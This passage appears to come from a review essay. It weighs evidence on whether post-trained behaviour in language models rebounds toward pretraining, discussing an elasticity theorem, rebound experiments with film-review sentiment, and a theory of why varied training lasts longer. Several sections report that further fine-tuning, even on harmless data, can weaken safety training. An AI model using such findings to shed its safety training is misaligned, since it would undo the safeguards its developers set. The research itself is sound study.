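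Their theorem states that, as D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes faster than its compression of D₁, by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|. OLMo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force F stretches both, but the stiffer spring moves less:

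F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

Here the size of a dataset corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the model's divergence from that dataset. The paper calls this property *elasticity* and infers that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining distribution.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that every token is a 0 or a 1, that the three datasets are statistically independent, and that the probabilities of their texts follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the Pareto assumption needs testing. Independence is unrealistic when the new data is meant to reverse the earlier training. The theorem also treats all the data as one pool, while a real model is trained on the new data last.

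Ji and colleagues' interpretation of the theorem also has a problem. The theorem is about a constant minus the compressed length, a quantity that rises when compression improves, but they treat a rise as worse compression. The theorem is therefore better support for a difference in speed than for the claim that the smaller dataset loses influence, and the experiments matter more than the theorem.

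### Resistance and rebound

The first experiment tested *resistance*, the idea that moving back towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved checkpoints one-third of the way through, two-thirds of the way through and at the end. They had each checkpoint answer a set of new prompts, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa.

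The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. For the first two checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset, it was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. In the closest case, the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. But training uses different texts in each direction, and the loss includes the entropy of the text as well as the model's divergence from it. If the earlier checkpoints' answers were more predictable, the backward loss would be lower even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

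The second experiment tested *rebound*. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews began with a higher share of positive text, but that share fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. It was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

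The effect also appeared when they used DPO for the reversal, with negative reviews as the preferred answers. This test is the closest the study comes to preference training, although SFT had taught the original behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that further fine-tuning can weaken safety training, even when the new data is harmless.

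A model that gives negative reviews a very low probability has a high loss on them, so its first updates are large. This can cause a fast fall even without a pull towards pretraining. Ji and colleagues also trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and again saw rebound.

### A trace that survives reversal

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Each SFT update raises the probability of the tokens in the training data and lowers the probability of tokens the model currently favours. The second effect works against the model's current behaviour, whichever stage of training produced it.

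Let S be the share of a model's answers that show a behaviour. At a given token, let aᵢ be the next-token probabilities among answers that show it, and bⱼ the probabilities among those that don't. In the simplest version of the theory, the push is proportional to

−S · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σ bⱼ²

A negative value is a push away from the behaviour. Suppose S is 0.95 and Σ bⱼ² is 0.1. If the answers that show the behaviour always use the same token, Σ aᵢ² is 1 and the push is about −0.95. If they are split equally among four tokens, Σ aᵢ² is 0.25 and the push is only about −0.23. A behaviour taught with varied wording should therefore last longer.

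The experiments fit both predictions. In base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues found that behaviour taught with a fixed template faded faster than behaviour taught with varied answers. They could also reverse both good and bad behaviour, and newly taught bad behaviour can be as unstable as newly taught good behaviour. After they had trained models to misbehave, a few steps of training on ordinary answers removed most of the misbehaviour.

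They then tested whether reversing the training erases its effects. They trained models on film reviews of one sentiment, reversed the training until the sentiment score was close to its original level, and repeated the first training. Models with a longer first round relearned the behaviour faster, although all started the last round with similar scores. The same happened with safety training and with misbehaviour. A model can therefore return to its original score and still differ from the original model, which a pull towards the pretraining distribution doesn't explain.

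Huang and colleagues could not measure the pushes directly, so these results are consistent with their theory but don't confirm its details. They used only SFT with limited data, and it isn't clear that behaviour taught by a long run of RLHF would fade or return in the same way.

### Simple to describe, or intact?

When an ability is easy to bring out, that is good evidence that it came from pretraining. If a short prompt raises a base model's score on mathematics problems from under 30% to 72%, pretraining must have supplied most of what the model needs to solve them. But this result doesn't show that the model keeps what it learned in pretraining when developers add the same behaviour by changing its weights.

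If a behaviour has a short description, training needs to add little information to produce it, but may still destroy much of what the model had learned. "Answer every question with yes" takes very few bits to describe, yet a model trained to do only that could lose nearly everything else. Conversely, a million new facts would need a long description, but a large enough network might learn them without getting worse at predicting other text.

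Real training also doesn't minimise the damage it does. In the toxicity experiments, for example, DPO worsened the model's predictions of Wikipedia text more than targeted changes with a similar effect on toxicity did.

The evidence that behaviours are easy to remove has a similar gap. These studies measured whether a behaviour disappeared, not whether the model's predictions recovered, and one can happen without the other. The RLHF models that Li and colleagues trained further on ordinary text still predicted such text worse than base models given the same training. In the wider evidence, *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of how safety tests fail, finds signs of shallow change in some models, but no proof that post-training affects only style or leaves the core of a model's reasoning unchanged.

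LIMA shows that a model can learn a behaviour from few examples and still get worse at predicting text. Zhou and colleagues found that as training went on, the model's answers improved while its perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, one of the sites its training data came from.
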